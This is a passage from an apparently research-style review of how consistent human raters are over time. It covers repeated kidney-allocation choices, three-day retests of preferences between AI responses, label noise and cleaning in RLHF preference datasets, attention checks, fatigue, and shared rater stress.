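The six repeated pairs show whether people change particular answers. To see whether they change how they decide, both teams fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, including answers to the pairs that appeared only once. Model stability is the extent to which two of these models make the same predictions.

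Sixty answers aren't enough to estimate a person's decision rule exactly, so the models would differ somewhat even if the person never changed. Boerstler and colleagues worked out how much by simulating people who never made mistakes in applying a fixed rule, such as comparing time on the waiting list first and using other features only to break ties. The table shows how often the fitted random forests, models that combine many simple decision trees, made the same prediction.

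| Models compared | Four features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Boerstler and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two rows as evidence that people change their decision-making model from one session to the next. But noise could produce the same gap. A person with fixed weights can still answer close calls inconsistently, and models fitted to different batches of those answers will disagree. The simulated people made no inconsistent choices, so the comparison can't distinguish a changing decision-making model from a fixed one with noise added.

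They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with each other. But the comparison between people used models based on all of each person's sessions, while the comparison of each person with themselves used models based on one session each. Models based on less data have more estimation error, which tends to lower the agreement between them, so the six-point gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves.

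Keswani and colleagues tested whether models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as kappa does. If a person's answers varied at random around a fixed rule, models from sessions a week apart would agree as well as models from sessions two days apart. Agreement was slightly lower for longer gaps, with a correlation of −0.12. This suggests that some people did change, but the time between sessions explains very little of the variation in agreement.

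### Predicting unstable people

Changes of either kind make people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability. Most participants were in the same half on both measures, 147 in the more stable half and 153 in the less stable half.

Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on everyone's choices together. The personal networks also predicted better than GPT-2 in every group. Lasting differences between people would produce this result, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

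A model can have a higher error rate for a person even when it has learned that person's preferences correctly. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. More training can't remove this error, because the person's next answer is partly random.

Errors that grow over time are better evidence of change. For networks trained on a person's first session, the published regression implies that the error rate rises over the next 240 questions by roughly 3 percentage points for people who were stable on both measures and roughly 7 points for those who were unstable on both. The unstable group's preferences may have changed after the first session. People in this group may also have answered more carelessly in later sessions, which would increase the errors even if their preferences stayed the same.

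### Noise or a considered change of mind

Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when someone gives different answers at different times. If the person changed their mind after thinking it over, the later answers should count for more. If the person got tired, the earlier answers are a better guide, and if the variation is random, a developer can average the answers.

People with high response stability relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and those who were also stable on the model measure gave increasing weight to the feature they already considered most important. This pattern could support either of the first two readings. They may have worked out what mattered to them through practice, in which case their later answers reflect a better-formed preference, or they may have been saving effort.

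Participants' self-reports at the end slightly support the idea that those with high response stability were saving effort. Everyone who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and participants with high stability tended to rate more features as important than their choices suggested. But when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words, the mismatch was no larger for those with high stability than for the others. Consistent answers may still come from a shortcut that the person wouldn't defend.

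The people who were unstable on both measures look more like they were switching at random. Their fitted models used many features in every session, and the weight on each feature kept changing. They also answered faster than people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable. Keswani and colleagues report that the shift in this group's weights grew strongly across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But they measured the shift by adding up the size of all changes so far. This total can never fall, so random movement back and forth would increase it too.

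The order of a person's answers would distinguish a change of mind from noise better than response stability, which ignores order. Six answers for A followed by four for B suggest a change of mind, whereas the same ten answers in a jumbled order suggest noise. Response stability is 60% in both cases.

Comparing repeats within a session to repeats across sessions would also help. Someone who contradicts an answer they gave 15 minutes earlier probably hasn't changed their moral views. If people were consistent within each session but not between sessions, a daily mood or a real change of view would be a more likely explanation. Repeated pairs appeared twice per session in both the five-feature and eight-feature experiments, but the published stability figures combine the two kinds of repeat. In the five-feature experiment, about 16 of every 17 pairs of answers come from different sessions,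 so the stable shares above mostly describe consistency between days.

Keswani and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could make both comparisons. But repeated answers are easily lost when data is reused for another purpose. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) models individual decisions with choices from Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, but leaves out the repeated pairs because they weren't a random sample of possible patients.

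Choices alone may never show whether a changed answer is noise or a change of mind, because they don't include people's reasons. Some evidence from other moral judgments points towards noise. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) studied dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and two standard questionnaires about morality. All three kinds of judgment were about equally stable, and when judgments changed, it was hard to explain the changes as people changing their minds in light of reasons.

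People sometimes reconsider when they explain their choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, using two pairs of patients for which many answers had changed in Boerstler and colleagues' work. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant as they discussed it. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided it might indicate quality of life.

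Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Missing information could make someone's answers inconsistent even if their values never changed. For example, a person might assume on Monday that a patient's dependents are young children, assume on Thursday that they are nearly adults, and choose differently.

Others settled a difficult choice with a single feature. When one patient would gain 10 years and the other 20, one person chose the patient who would live longer. Another thought that the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so these could be lasting priorities or rules made up on the spot. The interviews also encouraged people to reflect, so the share who reconsidered, four in 20, may be higher than it would be among people clicking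 through 60 pairs on a screen.

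## Asking the same rater again about AI responses

The kidney studies asked people the same question twice, but researchers in language technology rarely do. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the field's main archive for papers that reported test-retest agreement, which is how often one person gives the same judgment on the same item at two times. In September 2022 they found 56 among more than 80,000 papers. Many of the 80,000 involved no human labelling, so the ratio makes repeat questions look rarer than they are. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and 15 didn't give enough detail to work out the time between the two judgments. Papers that explained the repeats usually described them as a quality check, and none suggested that a person's inconsistency might be informative in itself.

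The search predates most of today's preference datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues have since found inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, but planned retests of raters' preferences about AI responses are still rare.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a three-day retest, one of the few in which the same raters judged AI responses again. Participants supplied facts about themselves and questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. A model answered each question twice, once with access to some of those facts and once without, and participants chose the response they would rather receive. Ten of them later judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

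| First answer | Chose the same response again | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Either | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages. They are wide, and they should be wider, because the formula treats the 75 comparisons as independent when only ten people made them. One or two unusually careless or decisive people could have moved the result by several points. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the two groups were equally consistent.

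Some of the 24 changed answers may have been moves from a preference to "about the same", which counted as changes, rather than reversals. Participants chose "about the same" in 148 of the study's 821 judgments (18%). If they chose it equally often in the retest, about 13 of the 24 changes were moves to a tie and about 11 were reversals.

### What 68% implies

Suppose every change was a reversal and each person picks the response they favour 80% of the time. They pick it on both days with probability 0.8², or 0.64, and pick the other response on both days with probability 0.2², or 0.04. These add up to 0.68, so a retest rate of 68% would result if one answer in five went against the person's own leaning.

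Agreement of 68% would also result if people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish this case from the earlier one, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. With four answers, all would match 41% of the time in the earlier case and 44% in this one, so a study would still need a lot of data to tell them apart.

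Which of these possibilities is true affects how well any reward model could do. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices that participants had called "much better", which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But the retest rate isn't necessarily the limit. If people picked their favoured response about 85% of the time on every pair, they would repeat their choices about 74% of the time, but a model that always predicted the favoured response would be right about 85% of the time, roughly 12 points more than the best model achieved. If they instead had firm preferences on 48% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, the retest rate and the best possible accuracy would both be about 74%, and the model would already be close to its limit.

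### Near-ties in the Bradley–Terry model

Near-ties are an obvious source of changed answers. The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to three gaps between a rater's scores for the two responses.

| Gap in value | Chance of choosing the more valued response | Chance of making the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 91% |

A person with a gap of 0.2 has a preference, but a retest would barely reveal it. If the chance of choosing one response is 0.5 + e, the chance of making the same choice twice is 0.5 + 2e². A lean of five percentage points therefore raises retest agreement by only half a percentage point.

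In the three-day retest, the "slightly better" rate of 58.6% implies a gap of about 0.9, and the "much better" rate of 73.9% implies a gap of about 1.7. These figures are rough because the samples are small, and the calculation treats all inconsistency as the result of close calls, though some of it was probably inattention. If the figures are accurate, people who called a response much better would still choose the other one about 15% of the time.

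An even split among different raters is weaker evidence of a near-tie. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from OpenAI's summarization data. Two summaries of a post about planning a road trip received 11 votes each. One summary of a post by someone dating a married man received all 22 votes. They argue that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two texts, which fits the unanimous vote well. The 11–11 vote is harder to interpret because raters may have been indifferent, or half may have consistently wanted the extra detail in the longer summary, which includes an additional question about the best route.

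Gooding and Mansoor also trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The model trained on the comparisons raters agreed on least learned most slowly, and the one trained on a representative range of agreement levels was the most accurate. The experiment can't show whether raters disagreed because they chose at random or because they had opposite tastes, since a reward model that gives each summary a single score for everybody would do poorly on contested pairs in either case.

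### How forced choice turns indifference into disagreement

When two people both consider a pair of responses equally good, they agree. If the interface makes them pick one, they will appear to disagree half the time, and each will contradict their own earlier answer half the time when asked again. A tie option lets them both record that the responses are equally good.

People often mark two responses as equally good when they have that option. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a study of AI systems that ask users clarifying questions, people compared pairs of conversations that ended in answers to the same question. They marked 39 of 96 comparisons (41%) as equally good.

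Indifference on that scale could produce a lot of apparent disagreement. Suppose 41% of the answers in a forced-choice study were random picks by people with no preference, while everybody else preferred the same response. Two people would disagree 20% of the time if everyone was indifferent about the same pairs, and 32% of the time if indifference was scattered independently across people and pairs. Agreement would be between 68% and 80%, much like the rates in published preference datasets, without any difference in taste.

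In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, instead of asking them to compare the responses. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the responses were acceptable to a majority. They regard this as a consensus that choosing a single winner would hide.

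The 79% mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The leniency matters for forced choice because participants accepted an average of nearly two responses per prompt, so picking one winner would often have meant rejecting a response they considered acceptable. They may still have preferred one acceptable response to another, which a yes-or-no question can't record.

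A tie option has its own weakness, because raters must decide how small a difference counts as a tie. One rater may call a tie whenever the choice takes some thought, while another almost never does. If both are consistent, their disagreement will persist on a retest and look like a difference in taste.

### Strength ratings and response times

Asking raters how much better one response is than the other measures closeness more finely than a tie option does. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" choices, because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent on retest. This left 291 of the 673 judgments in which the participant had stated a preference. The remaining judgments should be less noisy, but the filter also removes mild preferences that may be stable. Someone who has slightly preferred shorter responses for years would contribute little to such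 a dataset.

Rating the strength of a preference takes extra effort, and people may not be good at it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes inferring strength from signals such as response time. Response time also depends on reading speed and text length, so the method compares times only within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one rater.

ResponseRank sorts a rater's comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest. It trains the reward model to give faster choices a larger score gap between the chosen and the rejected response. If a rater decided one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the model might learn gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The method also places a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of each list, which pushes the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one in every comparison. Only the order of the times matters,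 so one very slow answer can't distort the result much. When a list contains just one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61–83% as much data. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the timing. Their test on real language data used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so neither test shows how informative timing would be when people read long chatbot responses. Echenique and colleagues point out that developers could record response times with very little extra equipment, so finding out would be inexpensive.

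Response time is also hard to interpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read responses before choosing between them. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which the paper interprets as a sign of indecision. Those who reread parts of the text were more likely to agree. Both habits take time, so a slow answer could come from a careful reader or an undecided one. A very fast answer may come from a strong preference or from someone clicking without reading.

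### Why 68% can't be compared with other datasets

Comparing the three-day retest with a published inter-rater rate does not give a reliable stable share, because the result varies widely with the rate chosen and can be negative. Participants in the retest changed their answers 32% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed about 37% of the time, which would give a stable share of 1 − 32/37, or 14%. OpenAI's summarization raters disagreed 28% of the time, which would give 1 − 32/28, or minus 14%. The more consistent group of InstructGPT raters disagreed 22.7% of the time, which would give minus 41%.

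The stable share can't be negative in the basic model, because the gap between inter-rater and retest disagreement is twice a variance, which can't be negative. So when the same people rate the same items, retest agreement can't be lower than inter-rater agreement, apart from sampling error. The negative results come from combining studies that differ in several ways. For instance, OpenAI screened its summarization raters and left out ties, while the retest counted a move to a tie as a change. If about 13 of the 24 changes were moves to a tie, leaving them out would raise retest agreement to roughly 82%.

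There is no inter-rater rate for the retested pairs because each participant judged responses to their own questions. A second person could judge the same pairs, but would be guessing which response suits someone else. For personalized responses, researchers may have to measure differences between people another way, such as by testing whether one person consistently prefers responses that use their personal information while another consistently prefers responses that don't.

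The rule that people agree with themselves at least as often as with others can also fail if everyone's answers shift in the same direction between sessions. People might then agree with each other both before and after the shift while contradicting their own earlier answers. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that events such as the #MeToo movement could cause such a shift, though one is unlikely over three days.

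### Both rates on the same items

Abercrombie and colleagues avoided these problems in their own experiment by measuring both kinds of agreement on the same people and texts. For each of four labelling tasks, they chose 50 texts that earlier labelers had disagreed about. Thirty crowdworkers started, and 16 completed every task twice, two weeks apart. The stable shares in the table are calculated from the published agreement rates.

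| Task | Two people agree | One person gives the same label twice | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Whether a word or phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

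More than three-quarters of the disagreement was noise, compared with a little under half on the controversial kidney pairs. But the raters were labelling texts rather than choosing what they preferred, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked texts that had caused disagreement, some of which were probably ambiguous.

All the workers were inconsistent, not just a few bad ones. Their individual retest agreement rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if all the workers were equally consistent.

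Abercrombie and colleagues expected the two social tasks, on offensiveness and sentiment, to be more subjective than the two linguistic ones. Raters of a subjective text should disagree with each other but repeat their own earlier answers, while raters of an ambiguous text should also contradict themselves. The results didn't follow this pattern, and the largest stable share of disagreement was on the supposedly objective question of whether one sentence implies another. People may have lasting differences in how strictly they apply a word like "implies", just as they may in what they consider offensive.

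Experts also couldn't identify the subjective texts by reading them. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. They settled the final categories by discussion, but these didn't explain the agreement rates. Studies that infer the cause of disagreement from the disputed responses alone may therefore misidentify it.

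### Repeated ratings of similarity

People look far more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar pairs of AI responses were, first overall and, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each session, every annotator rated three pairs a second time with the order of the responses swapped. All 24 repeat ratings on each of the three measures were within one point of the original.

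The standard was much more lenient than in the three-day retest, where a one-point move from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the choice. In the similarity study, ratings matched exactly in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity (67%), 18 for form (75%) and 19 for meaning (79%). The repeats also came in the same session, sometimes only a dozen items later, so people could have remembered some of their ratings. And with only 24 repeats, the study could have found no changes of more than one point even if their true rate was as high as 12%.

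Two annotators were within one point of each other 84% of the time for form, 82% for meaning and 78% overall. They therefore differed by two points or more in 16–22% of comparisons, while no annotator differed that much from their own earlier rating. The one-point differences between annotators may be largely noise, but the larger ones seem to have lasted at least through the session. Some of these larger differences may reflect settled ideas about what makes two texts alike, and others may come from a habit of giving high or low numbers, which would also persist from one rating to the next.

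## Inattention and fatigue in preference labelling

Retests measure how noisy people's answers are, but not how much of the noise comes from inattention. Developers rarely have retests, so they usually look for careless answers among the labels they already have. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used reward models to find suspicious labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then read a sample to work out what had gone wrong.

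### Checking labels against eight reward models

Yeh and colleagues picked eight reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a public test. For each pair of responses, they counted how many of the eight scored the crowdworker's choice higher.

| Models that scored the chosen response higher | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
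| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The top two rows make up just over 25% of the dataset, which the paper treats as a serious quality problem. But most of those labels are for pairs on which the models also disagreed with one another. On the 44% of pairs where all eight models favoured the same response, the crowdworkers chose the other one 16% of the time.

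The eight scores are not independent, because at least five of the models had trained on this same Anthropic dataset and at least six on another dataset, UltraFeedback. A model trained on a mistaken label may reproduce the mistake, so the committee could miss some errors. Models with the same training data may also share a bias and flag a correct label together.

### Six sources of unreliability

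Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each row of the table to find out why labels were unreliable. Three annotators judged every pair and explained their reasoning. Unlike the original crowdworkers, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The researchers then sorted three sets of problem cases by cause.

| Source | All models and most annotators opposed the label | Most annotators called both responses bad | Annotators disagreed with each other | Noise? |
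|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% | Yes |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% | Not if the taste lasts |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% | Not if the criteria last |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% | Partly |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% | Mostly |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 9% | 36% | 4% | Mostly |

In one case of mislabelling, a user who had mentioned board games asked for other date ideas, and the crowdworker chose a response that only talked about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. When another user asked for more things to do in San Diego, the choice was highly subjective, because one response offered Legoland and the zoo while the other offered shopping and craft beer. Someone who loves craft beer would probably choose the same way again.

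When both responses are harmful or useless, a forced choice is close to random, although some raters may be consistent in which one they consider less bad. Differences in raters' thresholds for a good answer are harder to classify as personal difference or noise. One rater may always be stricter than another, but the paper says that these choices can seem arbitrary when the responses differ only slightly.

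The published percentages match counts out of 33 pairs, 21 of them mislabelled, so the 64% figure describes those pairs and not the whole dataset. The researchers had drawn 40 pairs from the group whose labels all eight models opposed, so about half of that group's labels were clear mistakes. Those mistakes make up roughly 4% of the whole dataset. There must be more careless answers than that, because someone who clicks at random still picks the better response half the time. The 4% also leaves out mistakes on pairs where the models disagreed with each other.

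When the three annotators disagreed, the researchers attributed 94% of cases to subjective questions, criteria or thresholds, and only 2% to mislabelling. This suggests that people who have to explain their judgements make few labelling mistakes. But each annotator judged each pair only once, so these differences, like those in Zhang and colleagues' disputed pairs, may not persist if the annotators judged the same pairs again.

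### A slip or a minority taste

A reward model learns what most raters prefer, so people with unusual tastes will often contradict it. Suppose all eight models in the committee have learned that most people prefer a direct answer to a follow-up question. When raters choose between the two, the committee will flag every label from a rater who sincerely prefers follow-up questions, but only half the labels from a rater who clicks at random.

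*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same signal in the opposite way. The study took comparisons by PRISM participants from seven countries and kept those that contradicted a general reward model, on the theory that they show what is distinctive about each country. Because some may be annotator errors, the method gives less weight to labels that contradict the general model more strongly. This also gives less weight to the most unusual sincere preferences.

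Their results don't settle which reading is right. A model trained only on contradicting labels, without the weighting, correctly predicted 63% of the contradicting labels from new participants, against 27% for a model trained on all the labels. But it could have done this just by learning to reverse the general model's rankings, even if every contradicting label were a slip. It correctly predicted only 47% of all labels from new participants.

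Reversing the flagged labels is a more informative test, because it should correct the data if those labels are slips. Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that conflicted with all eight models' ratings, removed harmlessness pairs with low agreement, and kept the rest. A chatbot trained on the result won or tied 77% of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data, as judged by GPT-4o. Its responses averaged 7.32 on a separate reward model, compared with 5.30 for the other chatbot's. However, reversing every label with no or low agreement, whatever the cause, produced a score of 7.40. Scores like these can rise when cleaning corrects mistakes, but also when it reverses or removes labels that reflect a minority's tastes and the scoring model favours the majority's.

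A follow-up, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Some of the methods used a committee of six reward models. Removing the labels that most of the committee disagreed with gave the highest average score on all four datasets. Reversing those labels always did worse than removing them, and on three datasets it did worse than no cleaning. Therefore, either many of those labels weren't simple slips, or the committee was wrong about them.

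*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a check in which people agreed with 61% of the label reversals that researchers had made based on one reward model. The original rater may have been right in up to 39% of these cases.

Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck any label that conflicts with all the models. This would help separate slips from minority tastes, since annotators should usually correct a slip on a second look but repeat a choice that reflects a firm taste. The recheck would work best if annotators didn't know why they were seeing the pair again, because some might defer to the models.

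### Attention checks and other warning signs

Attention checks test for carelessness without relying on anyone's opinion of the responses. A survey might include the instruction "Answer with 'Disagree' for this item", or a statement that is false for anyone taking an online survey, such as "I have never used a computer". *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, excluded 20 participants (about 11%) who failed more than one of five checks or averaged under a second per response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a large multi-country preference dataset, removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality checks.

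Attention checks are usually easy to recognize, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out, so people can pass them and still do the real task badly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labelling, one annotator passed the checks but agreed little with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of only 0.13. The researchers excluded this person, who may have been careless or had a different idea of what counts as negative.

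Careful people also fail checks. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, note that a respondent can have a legitimate reason for an unusual answer, and that trick questions can damage cooperation. If careful participants pass each check 95% of the time, a study that requires them to pass all three of its checks will exclude 14% of them.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators with questions that have known answers. A comparison with one clearly better response is harder to recognize as a check than an instruction to click "Disagree", but it can't measure how carefully an annotator judges close calls.

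Researchers can also check attention by showing a rater two identical responses. If the interface allows ties, a rater who calls one of them much better probably isn't reading. If it forces a choice, such pairs can only reveal a habit of favouring one position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

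Goldammer and colleagues describe 14 measures of inattention that need no special questions and are based on fast answers, long runs of the same answer, or inconsistency. Some inconsistency measures compare a person's answers with the typical pattern in the sample, so, like the reward-model committee, they risk flagging people with unusual opinions as inattentive. Others compare a person's answers to similar questions with each other, so they don't penalize someone for a consistent minority view.

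Speed is an imperfect measure of attention, because people can choose quickly when one response is obviously better. *Tracing How Annotators Think* measured reading more directly. The text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data was blurred, and 300 participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. They uncovered less than 10% of the words in only 1.9% of trials. Even if those answers were all random, they would add at most about two percentage points to the disagreement between two people. Participants more often skipped the later parts of responses, which could add noise or produce a lasting preference for responses that begin well.

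Written reasons are weaker evidence of attention than they seem, and a plausible explanation doesn't prove that a label records what the rater preferred. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses from Anthropic's dataset and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write. They had no side-by-side view to remind them of their choice, so the result doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if asked again.

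AI may have written some explanations. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones. A rater who let a chatbot choose might look very consistent on a retest, but the retest would be measuring the chatbot's consistency instead of the rater's.

### Fatigue and drift

If raters get tired, their agreement should fall as the work goes on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled seven batches of 500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, which means disagreement between two students rose from about 6% to 32%.

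Some of the decline in agreement looks like fatigue. The average run of consecutive tweets given the same label grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two students. Speed didn't explain the decline. The biggest drop came after the students had stopped getting faster, and they labelled disputed tweets about as fast as unanimous ones.

The timing of the labels was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But the early batches had the shortest gaps, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of progress through the project. The students had discussed their disagreements during training, and their standards may have diverged afterwards. If so, some of the later disagreement would persist on a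 retest and count as a stable individual difference.

Hidden repeats can help separate drift from ordinary inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. For papers from 2026, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual tiredness doesn't explain the jump.

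In repeated phone surveys, people's answers seem to become more uniform. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* combines several studies in which people repeatedly reported how sharp, tired or stressed they felt. Its measure of carelessness rose by 0.22 over time, and the variance of answers fell by 0.363. But the measure classed 56% of all answers as careless, probably including many honest ones from people whose stress hadn't changed.

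Fatigue doesn't always make people less consistent. The review *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* notes that careless people may answer at random or give every question the same answer. Someone who gives the same answer every time will look consistent on a retest.

### Stress shared by many raters

If tired or distressed raters each make different mistakes, averaging over many raters will cancel most of the errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that averaging fails when stress pushes raters' judgments in the same direction. They suggest that people under strain may favour responses that immediately acknowledge and validate feelings.

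In one model, a fraction f of answers come from raters under stress, and stress changes the probability of choosing a given response by δ. The average probability shifts by f × δ. If 20% of answers come from stressed raters and stress adds 15 percentage points, a response that would have received 50% of the votes receives 53%. Adding more raters won't remove the shift, even if they work independently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response scores about 0.12 higher than the alternative as a result, and training the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses can magnify this advantage.

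Shared working conditions also make raters' answers correlated. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average is only as precise as one from about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and don't claim to have shown that the effect occurs. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, and they say that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. They predict, among other things, that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content. To test this, researchers would need companies' private records of who judged what and when, and would have to rule out changes in the mix of tasks.

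Other working conditions seem to shift labels. According to *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators in an earlier experiment marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when they answered questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen, but 33.8% in a version with a different question order.

A shift shared by all raters may not show up as disagreement. If stress raised every rater's chance of choosing A from 50% to 65%, the chance that two raters disagree would fall from 50% to 45.5%.

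### How much disagreement careless raters cause

The clearest way to measure the effect of carelessness would be to compare agreement before and after removing people who failed a check unrelated to their opinions. NVIDIA removed answers that disagreed with the rest, so the large gains in agreement in its datasets don't measure carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure doesn't show whether the remaining raters disagreed less. In the kidney experiments, leaving out quick answers didn't make people look more consistent.

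Exclusion rates allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from inattention. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* excluded 11% of participants, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 16% of judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed about 37% of the time. Suppose 11% of the answers in a dataset with that rate of disagreement were coin tosses. Two answers to the same question would both be attentive 79% of the time, and in the other 21% of cases they would disagree half the time. Removing the coin tosses would reduce disagreement from 37% to about 34%. If 16% of the answers were coin tosses, it would fall to about 32%.

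On these assumptions, careless raters cause roughly a tenth to a seventh of the disagreement. In Abercrombie and colleagues' retest, all noise together accounted for more than three-quarters of the disagreement, and every worker contributed to that noise. Most of it would probably remain if a developer removed everyone who clicked at random.

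## Repeated ratings of faces, artworks and smells

Psychologists who study taste measure noise in attentive people's answers by having them rate the same faces, paintings or smells twice. A numerical rating carries more information than a choice between two options, and repeated ratings let researchers separate the sources of variation.

### The five parts of a rating

The usual model treats a rating as a sum:

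rating = overall mean + leniency + shared quality + personal taste + occasion noise.

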